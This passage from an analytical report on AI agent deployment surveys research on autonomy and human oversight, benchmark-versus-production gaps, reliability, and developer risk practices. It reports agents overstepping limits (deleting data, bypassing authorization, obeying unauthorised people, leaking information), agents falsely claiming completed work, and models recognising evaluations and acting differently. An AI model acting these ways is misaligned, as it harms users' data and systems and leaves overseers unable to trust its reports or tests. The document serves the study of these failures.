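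The sample probably makes deployers look more careful than they are. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies chose whether to take part. An agent that a company had shut down after a disaster would probably not have been among the 86. Six of the 20 interviewed teams were still running pilots, where one would expect tight limits anyway. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, and advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

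### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. Claude classified each call from its context. It judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

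The study also found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

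That is plausible, though the drift described by Vaughan could also produce the rise in automatic approval. The interruptions don't clearly show which explanation is right. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder tasks.

Anthropic claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45. If capability alone set the limit, one would expect sudden jumps when new models came out, but there were none, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already have worked for longer. Within the company, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled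 between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. It cautions that this number measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model runs, and comes from tests with no real consequences. An agent that fails half the time is worth using only if the harm from a failure is no greater than the benefit of a success, so people may be right to give models shorter tasks even if the models can do much longer ones.

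The overhang fits the view that users are cautious, since reckless users would presumably have given their agents all the freedom they could handle. But it may also exist just because most people have small jobs to do, which would fit the median turn length of around 45 seconds.

### What the averages leave out

The share of actions that are irreversible understates the risk per task, because agents take many actions in each task. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and these occurred at random, about a third of 50-action tasks would include at least one. Such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer tasks would include one, but those tasks would carry more of the risk. Long software jobs also contribute many routine file edits to Anthropic's sample, which makes riskier actions look rarer than they would in a count of deployments. Even when an action is reversible, the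 company has to notice the mistake in time to fix it.

Human involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% for the simplest to 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Anthropic also found agents trading cryptocurrency autonomously and retrieving patients' medical records, but couldn't tell whether such actions were real or part of a test. To protect privacy, it left out groups of actions that came from very few customers, which could easily include an unusual and dangerous deployment.

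Anthropic sells the agents it studied, used its own model to classify their behaviour, and could not observe agents built on other companies' models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges the wider problem that analyses published by AI laboratories often answer the laboratories' own questions. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's use, while Anthropic collected the data.

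Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, studied agent use without relying on Anthropic's data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of them supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, which is broadly consistent with Anthropic's finding, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

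General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove much of this growth. They make it harder to cap losses. A company may set a $50 limit on its payment tool, but the agent can bypass that limit if it can also open the bank's website and is already logged in. However, Stein measured use by downloads and couldn't see whether anyone then ran the tools.

### Whether the limits follow the stakes

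If deployers are making reasoned bets, they should give agents more freedom where failures would do little harm and less where they would do a lot. Many programmers say they do this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. More than half would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%). But a third admitted that they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

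*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between agents' autonomy and the stakes of their work. The researchers surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards or closer review. For most types of action, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved actions without close review more often than the others did.

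The kind of work is only a rough guide to the stakes, since security work on a hobby project may matter less than documentation for a hospital. Many of the developers had also taken precautions, with 53% restricting their agents' access and 50% requiring extra human review for high-risk changes. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid panel, so their respondents may not be typical. Still, the safety-critical result suggests that people don't routinely weigh the consequences of failure before deciding how closely to check the work, and personal habit seems to matter a good deal.

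Companies as a whole look more cautious than individual programmers. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Yet 72% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, as one would expect of people who had kept the risks small. The software company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey, and both had an interest in that answer. A year later, all of the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms in another survey still limited agents to looking things up, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026).

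Other recent surveys suggest this restraint is far from universal. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87% said their controls needed to work better. A company that doubts its own controls can't be very sure its losses are limited.

### Newer measurements

In Anthropic's later data, people used agents for more consequential work over time. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21% over that period. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each prompt led to about 10 actions on average. They evidently kept control of the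 goal, but an agent that chooses a bad method can still delete a database. The study excluded sessions that ran without a user present, which probably had the least supervision.

Many people no longer approve an agent's actions one by one. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about certain commands. When prompts appeared, users approved 97% of them. Some of these people may have been working in sandboxes, where skipping the prompts is a reasonable bet, but the figures don't separate them from people working on live systems.

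Since August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have by default used an automated check instead. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic made the change partly because paid testers in an experiment had approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If the check works well, the bet may be safer than before, but deployers now rely more on Anthropic's judgement of what is dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't know which of their files are important.

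Companies may also find it harder to keep people involved as agents do more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic uses agents far more heavily than most companies do. Others that follow it will have to limit losses mainly by restricting agents' access, keeping backups and running automated checks, though tighter controls can make an agent less useful.

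Some companies appear to have become stricter. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations using autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said they already let agents make certain production changes without human review, or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered, and the question combined current practice with plans. If the change is real, though, many deployers are adjusting their bets as they learn more, while more than half are still willing to let an agent change live systems based on automated tests alone.

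## How well tests predict what agents do in real use

A company can learn how an agent will behave by testing it or by watching it at work. If tests predicted real use well, developers could find most failures before release, and deployers could use a reliable failure rate in the break-even calculation. But a company that waits for better results from tests that predict poorly will still know little about the agent's behavior in real use when it deploys.

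The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system performs in tests and how it performs in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes it to three problems. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to measure, good scores often fail to predict what happens once people use the system, and no set of tests can cover every use people will find. To illustrate the second problem, the report cites a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

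That study was about conversation rather than agents. With agents, the gap has more specific causes, some of which are much easier for a tester to remove than others.

### Repeated runs and long tasks

Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single run. But an agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. If it succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸).

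Independence here means that each run has the same 90% chance of success, whatever the task and whatever happened in earlier runs. Real agents succeed more often on some tasks than on others. Suppose an agent always completes nine of ten tasks and never completes the tenth. It has a 90% chance of completing a randomly chosen task once, and the same chance of completing it eight times in a row. If it instead always completes half the tasks and completes the other half 80% of the time, its chance on a single run is still 90%, but its chance of eight successes in a row is 58%.

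A tester who runs each task once can't tell these agents apart, but a deployer would want to treat them very differently. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, such as refunds in a foreign currency, the company can give those tasks to a person, but if it fails at random, the company can't safely leave any task unattended. The 43% figure matters most for recurring jobs, such as a nightly check of the accounts. For customer tickets, which the agent handles only once each, the single-run score is the right guide to the number of failures.

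Agents' results also vary when a test is repeated. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites a finding from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, that agents with a 60% success rate on single runs might be consistent only 25% of the time over repeated runs.

Long tasks magnify small error rates. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, compared with 90% for an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time. On a five-step test, the same two agents would score 95% and 99.5%, so they would look almost equally good.

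Like the earlier 50-step example, this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. In practice, a wrong assumption early in a task can spoil every later step. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, describes web agents that completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks when they were part of a longer interaction history. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. Those results date from 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks.

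The higher the required success rate, the shorter the tasks an agent can handle. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task of nearly five hours. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, a 90% success rate would limit it to tasks of about 45 minutes, and a 99% rate to tasks of about four minutes. Newer models can do longer tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

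### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what a single score leaves out. They drew on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total.

| Dimension | What a reliable agent does | How the researchers tested it |
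|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Gets the same result on repeated runs, with similar steps and costs | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Copes with new wording, changed data formats and faulty tools | Reworded each task five ways, changed formats and injected faults |
| Predictability | Gives a confidence rating that matches its results | Asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
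| Safety | Breaks few rules, and does little harm when it breaks one | Had a language model look for violations and rate their severity |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. These tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

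Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that solved a task once often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most handled faulty tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

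Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at giving successes higher confidence than failures, and some of the newest models are worse at it. An agent that reports 80% confidence in everything and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell which fifth of the work to check. Any rule that lets an agent act alone when it is confident and ask for help when it isn't depends on the agent's ability to distinguish its successes from its failures, which has improved less than calibration.

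The slow progress in reliability partly reflects how the researchers defined it. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent whose success rate rises from 10% to 50% therefore drops from 0.64 to 0, though most customers would prefer the improved version. Agents also lose points for reaching the right result in different ways, which matters to an auditor who needs a repeatable process but not to many deployers.

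The overall score also leaves out safety, which Rabanser and colleagues reported separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. On τ-bench, the most recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and excludes deliberate attacks. It is good evidence that a rising accuracy score doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour, but weaker evidence about how consistently an agent will behave in some other job.

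### Tidier data, tools and machines

Testers usually write clear instructions and supply tools that work. Gupta tested agents under worse conditions, using 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original instructions. When Gupta reworded the requests and added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, as real customers do, the rate fell to 88.1%, so the agents failed nearly four times as often. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model and 20 tasks is a small sample, but Rabanser and colleagues also found that some recent models are sensitive to wording.

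A test typically starts with a fresh copy of everything and ends before anyone updates the software. In production, agents often run in containers, packages of software that a hosting platform can stop and replace at any time. Normal web services tolerate this because they store important data outside the container. But an agent may be halfway through a task, or waiting for a manager to approve a payment, when its container is stopped.

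*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) studied 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a popular framework for making agents. Of these, 265 needed to keep conversations, paused tasks or memories between requests. A restart would erase that information in 37.4% of the 265, and replacing the container would erase it in 41.5%. A manager returning to approve a payment might then find that the request no longer exists.

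An interrupted agent can also repeat an action. If the platform stops it after it charges a customer but before it saves a record of the charge, it may charge the customer again when it resumes. Default settings make interruptions more likely. LangGraph's production server can take up to 180 seconds to finish its work after a request to stop, but Docker, a widely used container platform, forces it to close after ten by default. These failures have little to do with the model, so a model with a higher benchmark score would lose the same information.

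The researchers excluded the smallest projects, but their sample probably still includes many demonstrations that no business relies on. Companies that run agents for paying customers may set them up more carefully.

The machine a test runs on can also make an agent look better or worse than it is. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, an Amazon paper, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Removing the limits on memory and time raised the agents' scores by roughly 5% to 10%. Network speed and the reliability of the servers that run the model also matter, and Lichtenberg reports that such factors can shift results by 5 to 10 percentage points. Leading models' scores tend to be close together, so a shift of that size could change which one a buyer picks. Anoop Deoras, an applied science director at Amazon Web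 Services, told Lichtenberg that gains from relaxed limits aren't real, because production has constraints "that you have to respect".

Testers also have to decide how to count runs that crash. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), another analysis of Terminal-Bench, excluded roughly 27% of trials because the infrastructure had failed. That makes sense when the aim is to study the model, but a customer waiting for a refund is affected whether the model or the server fails. If an agent passed 70% of the remaining trials, it would have completed only about 51% of all trials.

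The software around the model, known as the harness, also affects the result. In one of the Amazon paper's examples, a model's edit is meant to replace a single piece of code, but the harness replaces every match. A deployer who reads a developer's published score and then runs the model in a different harness is using a product the developer didn't test.

### Cooperative users and absent attackers

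Hiring people to talk to an agent thousands of times is expensive, so testers often have another language model play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic these simulated customers are. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers facing the same agent.

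The simulated users were easier to deal with than real people. They gave all the necessary details at the start, stayed polite, and adapted without complaint when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to push back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. The simulated users also gave overly generous ratings afterwards. On a 0–100 scale of similarity to real people, the best simulated user scored 76, while groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers.

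*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives an example of the generous ratings. A real user asked for a YouTube channel package, including image files for a logo and a banner. When the researchers replayed the request with a simulated user and two agents, the image tool failed both times. One agent still delivered files and the other delivered only written prompts for making images, but the simulated user gave both similar approval. A company that relied on such ratings could release an agent that doesn't do what its customers ask.

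An agent's score also depends on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested the same agent with two versions of Claude Sonnet playing the customer, and the agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points.

Using simulated users instead of people may have only a modest effect on success rates if testers choose the simulator well. In Zhou and colleagues' main results, after they sorted tasks by difficulty, the closest simulated user produced success rates about 10 percentage points away from those with people. Different groups of people differed from one another by about 8 points. However, these people were paid participants playing a role, and someone who has actually missed a flight may be angrier and less clear than any of them.

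Most tests also leave out people who want the agent to fail. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with live OpenClaw agents that had email, chat, files and a command line, sometimes in a friendly way and sometimes trying to cause trouble. The agents sometimes obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information or damaged their own systems. In several cases they reported finishing a task when they had not. Most of these failures would not have appeared in a benchmark where everyone is honest about who they are.

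Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. They gave the agents very broad permissions and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people contact an agent, so a carefully configured agent would probably have done better. But many users aren't careful, and the experiment resembles their situation more than a standard benchmark does.

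The researchers ran the agents on isolated virtual machines, a sensible precaution for any test this realistic because testing can affect outside systems. OpenAI's testing did so in the July 2026 incident that Forlini (2026) covers in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### Leaked answers and recognised tests

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which can include benchmark questions and their solutions. A model may then score well by reproducing answers instead of working them out, and its score will overstate how well the model can solve new problems.

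An agent can also find answers during the test. In SWE-Bench-Pro, agents fix problems in real software projects, but the public test copies include changes made later in each project's history. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon found that this leak raised some models' scores by up to 6.9%. In real use, an agent fixing a new bug has no later changes to copy from.

Testers can close a leak once they know about it. They have a harder problem when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can mislead testers in either direction. The model may look safer than it is because it behaves well when evaluated, or less safe because it behaves badly when it detects that nothing in the simulation has real consequences.

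Models recognise ordinary safety tests too often for developers to ignore the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising an evaluation roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in production.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they stated that they were in a test. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. These accounts are compatible, since a model can recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based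 on experiments with 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless testers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

Whether an agent recognises a test probably matters less when testers are looking for everyday mistakes than when they want to know if it will break a rule it understands. An agent that misreads "old" and deletes the wrong folder would likely make the same mistake whether or not it recognised the test.

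### Common failures that researchers rarely studied

A tester can miss a failure by never looking for it, even after repeating every run, using real customers and preventing every leak. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, compared the failures that researchers study with those that programmers report. They screened 68,816 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found 185 about safety-relevant failures in AI-written code. They also searched 16,586 problem reports on GitHub about coding tools and models, and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use.

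The three most common failures in the reports were almost absent from the papers:

- Constraint violations, in which the agent breaks an explicit instruction. One programmer told an agent only to add new code, but it changed an existing configuration file and the system wouldn't start.
- Destructive operations, in which the agent permanently deletes data, code or system files without permission. These appeared in 134 reports and none of the papers. One agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code.
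- Authorization bypasses, in which the agent gets around limits on what it may access. These appeared in 100 reports and, again, in none of the papers.

Researchers had paid more attention to models writing code that depends on software packages that don't exist. Six papers covered this problem, but it appeared in only one of the 547 reports. In 86 reports, the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, but no paper in the collection covered this.

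Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the failures as high or critical in severity. One agent set up an expensive cloud database for a small dataset, and its owner found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. But these reports don't show how severe the average failure is, because few people report trivial ones. Like the Agent Incident Registry, they also can't show how often agents fail.

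The comparison with research may also be a little unfair. For most of 2020 to 2025, models wrote code and people ran it, so researchers had few chances to see an agent delete a live database. The collection also omits work from 2026 and tests that developers run privately. Even so, benchmarks for coding agents commonly check whether the finished program passes its tests, and an agent can pass this check even if it deletes an unrelated folder.

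These findings give some support to the view that real use reveals what testers overlook, but they don't show that the public had to find these failures first. Before release, a tester can put a folder in a sandbox, tell the agent to leave it alone, and check afterwards whether it is still there.

### Tests that do predict real use

Much of the evidence for a gap between test results and real use comes from people who were looking for one. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) describe 28 examples of good test results that didn't carry over to real use. In one, a hospital system for detecting sepsis missed 67% of cases despite strong results in internal validation. Many of the examples don't involve agents, and a collection of failures can't show how often good test scores are followed by good results in real use.

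Published scores are fairly repeatable. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon used a single harness to match or exceed 61 of 66 scores that model developers had published. Four of the other five were on the benchmark with the leaked history. Developers therefore don't seem to be inventing their scores or relying on secret tricks, although a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing.

Tests can also underestimate agents. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, accuracy rose significantly, because some correct work had counted as wrong under the original answer key. Strict time limits have a similar effect if the real job allows an agent to work all night.

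Test scores seem most trustworthy when the test closely resembles the job. Albayaydh and colleagues call agents' progress credible in choosing a tool for a single request, completing short tasks on websites and doing narrowly defined programming work. An agent that sorts invoices into six categories has a job much like a benchmark, and its owner could probably get a good estimate of its error rate by testing it on a few hundred past invoices. The estimate would get worse if the owner also asked the agent to settle disputes with suppliers.

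A test for a specific problem, such as restarts, can predict failures well. Mastouri and colleagues used the code and configuration files of 12 agent systems to predict how they would handle restarts, replacements and other interruptions, then deliberately caused those interruptions. Of the 16 failures they predicted, 14 occurred, and the systems survived in all seven cases where they were expected to. A company could therefore find most of these problems before any customer encounters them. Repairing them is harder, since only two thirds of the developers' repairs in the study fully solved the problem.

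Developers have also made tests harder to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tests that imitated real deployment reduced signs of test recognition from at least 100 times the production rate to at most 2.6 times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler check, in which a developer compares how often its model mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in one evaluation of attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. The report cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

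Deployers can do some of this testing themselves, although most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used no benchmark. A company could run an agent five times on each of 100 old customer tickets, in a sandbox with copies of its real tools, and restart the software partway through some runs. If the agent fails a ticket all five times, it almost certainly has trouble with that kind of request, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would fail all five only once in 100,000 sets of runs. That agent would fail at least one of five runs about 41% of the time, but a single run only 10% of the time, so running each ticket once would miss many of its weak spots.

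Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require agents to meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving from a sandbox to production, and raise those levels as the agents gain autonomy. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant to someone who reads its work, but isn't acceptable if it works alone.

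## Which risks developers notice and which they fix

A team can know that its agent sometimes leaks customer data and still release it, because a fix would take months or would stop the agent from doing its job. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) studied how developers make such choices in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewing 35 people from different product teams at IBM. All of them had built agents for users and had tried to deal with the agents' risks.

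Lee and colleagues adapted a three-part scheme from research on why people do or don't follow security advice. Before developers fix a risk, they have to know about it (awareness), think it worth the effort (motivation), and have the means to fix it (ability). Each gap needs a different remedy. For example, training won't help a developer who knows about a leak but has no time to fix it.

Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles that most concerned them for their product, from a list of eight that included privacy, fairness and accountability. They also rated how relevant certain risks were. In the interview they ranked five of the risks they had rated relevant and explained the order. They then drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls stop a cause from leading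 to the risk, and protective controls limit the harm afterwards. For the deleted lease, asking for approval before any deletion would be a preventive control, and a backup would be a protective one.

The table shows the main obstacles that developers described.

| Stage | Obstacle | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | No established guidance | 9 |
| Awareness | Hype that obscured the real risks | 8 |
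| Motivation | Engineering cost | 22 |
| Motivation | Unclear ownership of the risk | 15 |
| Motivation | Lost performance | 12 |
| Motivation | Competing business priorities | 10 |
| Motivation | Time pressure | 9 |
| Ability | Controls that are themselves built on language models | 17 |
| Ability | Lack of mature controls | 13 |
| Ability | Lack of ways to assess risks | 10 |

These are counts of people who raised a point in conversation, so a low number doesn't mean that everyone else disagreed.

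### Risks close to the product

Nineteen developers worried about inaccuracy, 16 about actions that nobody could trace or explain afterwards, and 14 about leaks of confidential or personal information. Most of these worries came from the features that make a product an agent. For example, an early error can spoil later steps, so one developer of an IT agent set a minimum score of 80%, below which they thought the agent would do more harm than good.

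Eight developers worried that an agent would break the rules it was given. Teams typically write these rules into the prompt, but the model may not follow them, and one developer concluded that the constraints "are not really constraints". At another developer's company, the security team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine.

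Developers gave less thought to harms beyond the product, such as job losses. Only three of the 35 chose human, social and environmental wellbeing as one of their three principles. Just one ranked the effect on jobs, and put it fourth out of five. But the method may exaggerate this gap, because Lee and colleagues asked which principles mattered for the developer's own product, and the ranking exercise included only risks linked to those principles. A developer who worried about job losses in general could easily have finished the interview without mentioning them.

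Product risks and wider harms also overlap. Eighteen developers chose privacy and security, and a leak of customer records hurts customers as well as the business. The broader privacy problem Lee and colleagues had in mind is that agents need access to people's personal data and activity logs to work at all. A product team has less reason to discuss this problem if no client complains.

Nine developers said the field was too new to have established practices or experienced people to ask. One said there were "zero resources available". They relied instead on their own judgement and on what they knew from building other AI systems. This would help more with familiar problems like inaccuracy than with problems specific to agents.

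### How developers ranked risks

Developers usually ranked a risk higher when it threatened the business. Fourteen gave priority to risks that would make the agent do its task badly, 13 to those that would put users off, 12 to failures in production, and 11 to breaches of regulations. One put redundant actions first because repeated steps would frustrate users. Another prioritized the risk of exposing personal data to outside tools because clients always asked about it.

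This way of ranking probably works well for mistakes that customers notice, but it works less well for rare failures and for harm to people who aren't customers. Regulation partly corrects this by making harm to others a cost for the company.

Some developers ranked risks higher when they were harder to fix. One put leaks of confidential information first, explaining that nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Others moved a risk down because the fix looked easy. Fourteen developers considered how much they trusted the model and the software around it. One of them put invented or incorrect tool calls last because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". That may have been reasonable for the model in question, but the team would need to revisit the judgement whenever the model changed.

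Developers didn't always fix the risks they ranked highly. The most common obstacle was the engineering work of building software for each control and maintaining it as new attacks appear. Ownership was another obstacle. One team depended on a tool with a security weakness, but the team that built the tool didn't consider the weakness a priority. A developer of a banking agent said that mistakes were "not tolerable for this product", but also that the organisation was responsible if the agent's behaviour couldn't be made reproducible.

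Fewer developers mentioned time pressure than engineering effort, which suggests that a race with competitors is only part of the explanation. But the two reasons are hard to separate, because a month of engineering work matters more when the release is three weeks away.

### A test result that nobody trusts

An invented example, based on problems the developers described, shows how the three stages interact. Suppose a team is building an agent to answer questions from a client's staff about contracts. The client supplies 40 real questions, and two lawyers grade the agent's answers. They agree that 30 are right and four are wrong, but disagree about the other six. The agent's score is therefore between 75% and 90%, and the team's minimum is 80%.

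More discussion between the lawyers wouldn't settle the matter. Even if they agreed that 34 of the 40 sampled answers (85%) were correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The team knows the agent makes mistakes, but not whether it makes too many. A developer of a legal agent at IBM similarly said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

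The team is also motivated, because wrong answers about contracts could drive away the client. But a better test would need several hundred graded questions, and the client has no more to offer. The lawyers are expensive, and the release is three weeks away. The engineers think grading legal answers is the client's job, while the client assumes the developer has already tested the product.

The team could add a second model to check the first one's answers. If the agent gets 150 of 1,000 answers wrong and the checker catches 120 of those, 30 wrong answers reach the staff. If it catches 40, 110 reach them. To find out how many the checker catches, the team would need reliable grades, which it lacks. This is one reason to be wary of controls built on language models. Seventeen of the IBM developers were wary of them, and one called such a control "another point of failure".

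The team might then narrow the agent so that it quotes the relevant clause but doesn't interpret it. Staff can check a quotation much more easily than a legal opinion, though they also get less help. A disclaimer would be quicker to add and wouldn't limit what the agent can do, but it shifts the checking to users. An IBM developer whose team had used one described it as "just giving up". The team might also release the agent as planned, perhaps because the engineers trust the latest model or nobody has the authority to delay the release. The team doesn't learn in any of these cases whether the original agent met its 80% minimum.

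### Controls that make an agent less useful

Developers often reduced risk by giving their agents less freedom. Fifteen had limited how far their agents could adapt, for example by fixing the order of steps or the format of the answers. Eight had limited or adjusted the agent's use of tools, seven required human approval for some decisions, and five gave the agent easier goals. Lee and colleagues see this as the central tension in building agents, because customers are paying for the same qualities that create the risks.

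One team had replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries. The agent could handle more kinds of request, but its results were harder to repeat. By the time of the interview, the team had moved the product to a predefined workflow, giving up some of the agent's flexibility.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on what a failure costs. Suppose an agent handles 600 easy tasks and 400 hard ones a month and saves $20 on each. It makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 easy tasks and one of every 200 hard tasks. The table compares the company's average monthly gain from using the agent for all the tasks with its gain from using it only for the easy ones.

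| Cost of a mistake | All tasks | Easy tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $7,000 | $9,000 |
| $500 | $18,700 | $11,700 |

When a mistake costs $5,000, the company does better with the narrower agent. If the company can undo most of the damage, so that a mistake costs $500, it gives up more than a third of the gain by narrowing the agent. Protective controls can therefore let an agent keep freedom that preventive controls would remove. Some IBM developers had made their agents' actions reversible for this purpose, but noted that not every action can be undone.

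Preventive controls can also be precise. One developer had confidential information in a sales database and didn't want it to reach Google Search, so the agent could use either tool but not both together. This restriction would barely limit the agent unless a task needed both.

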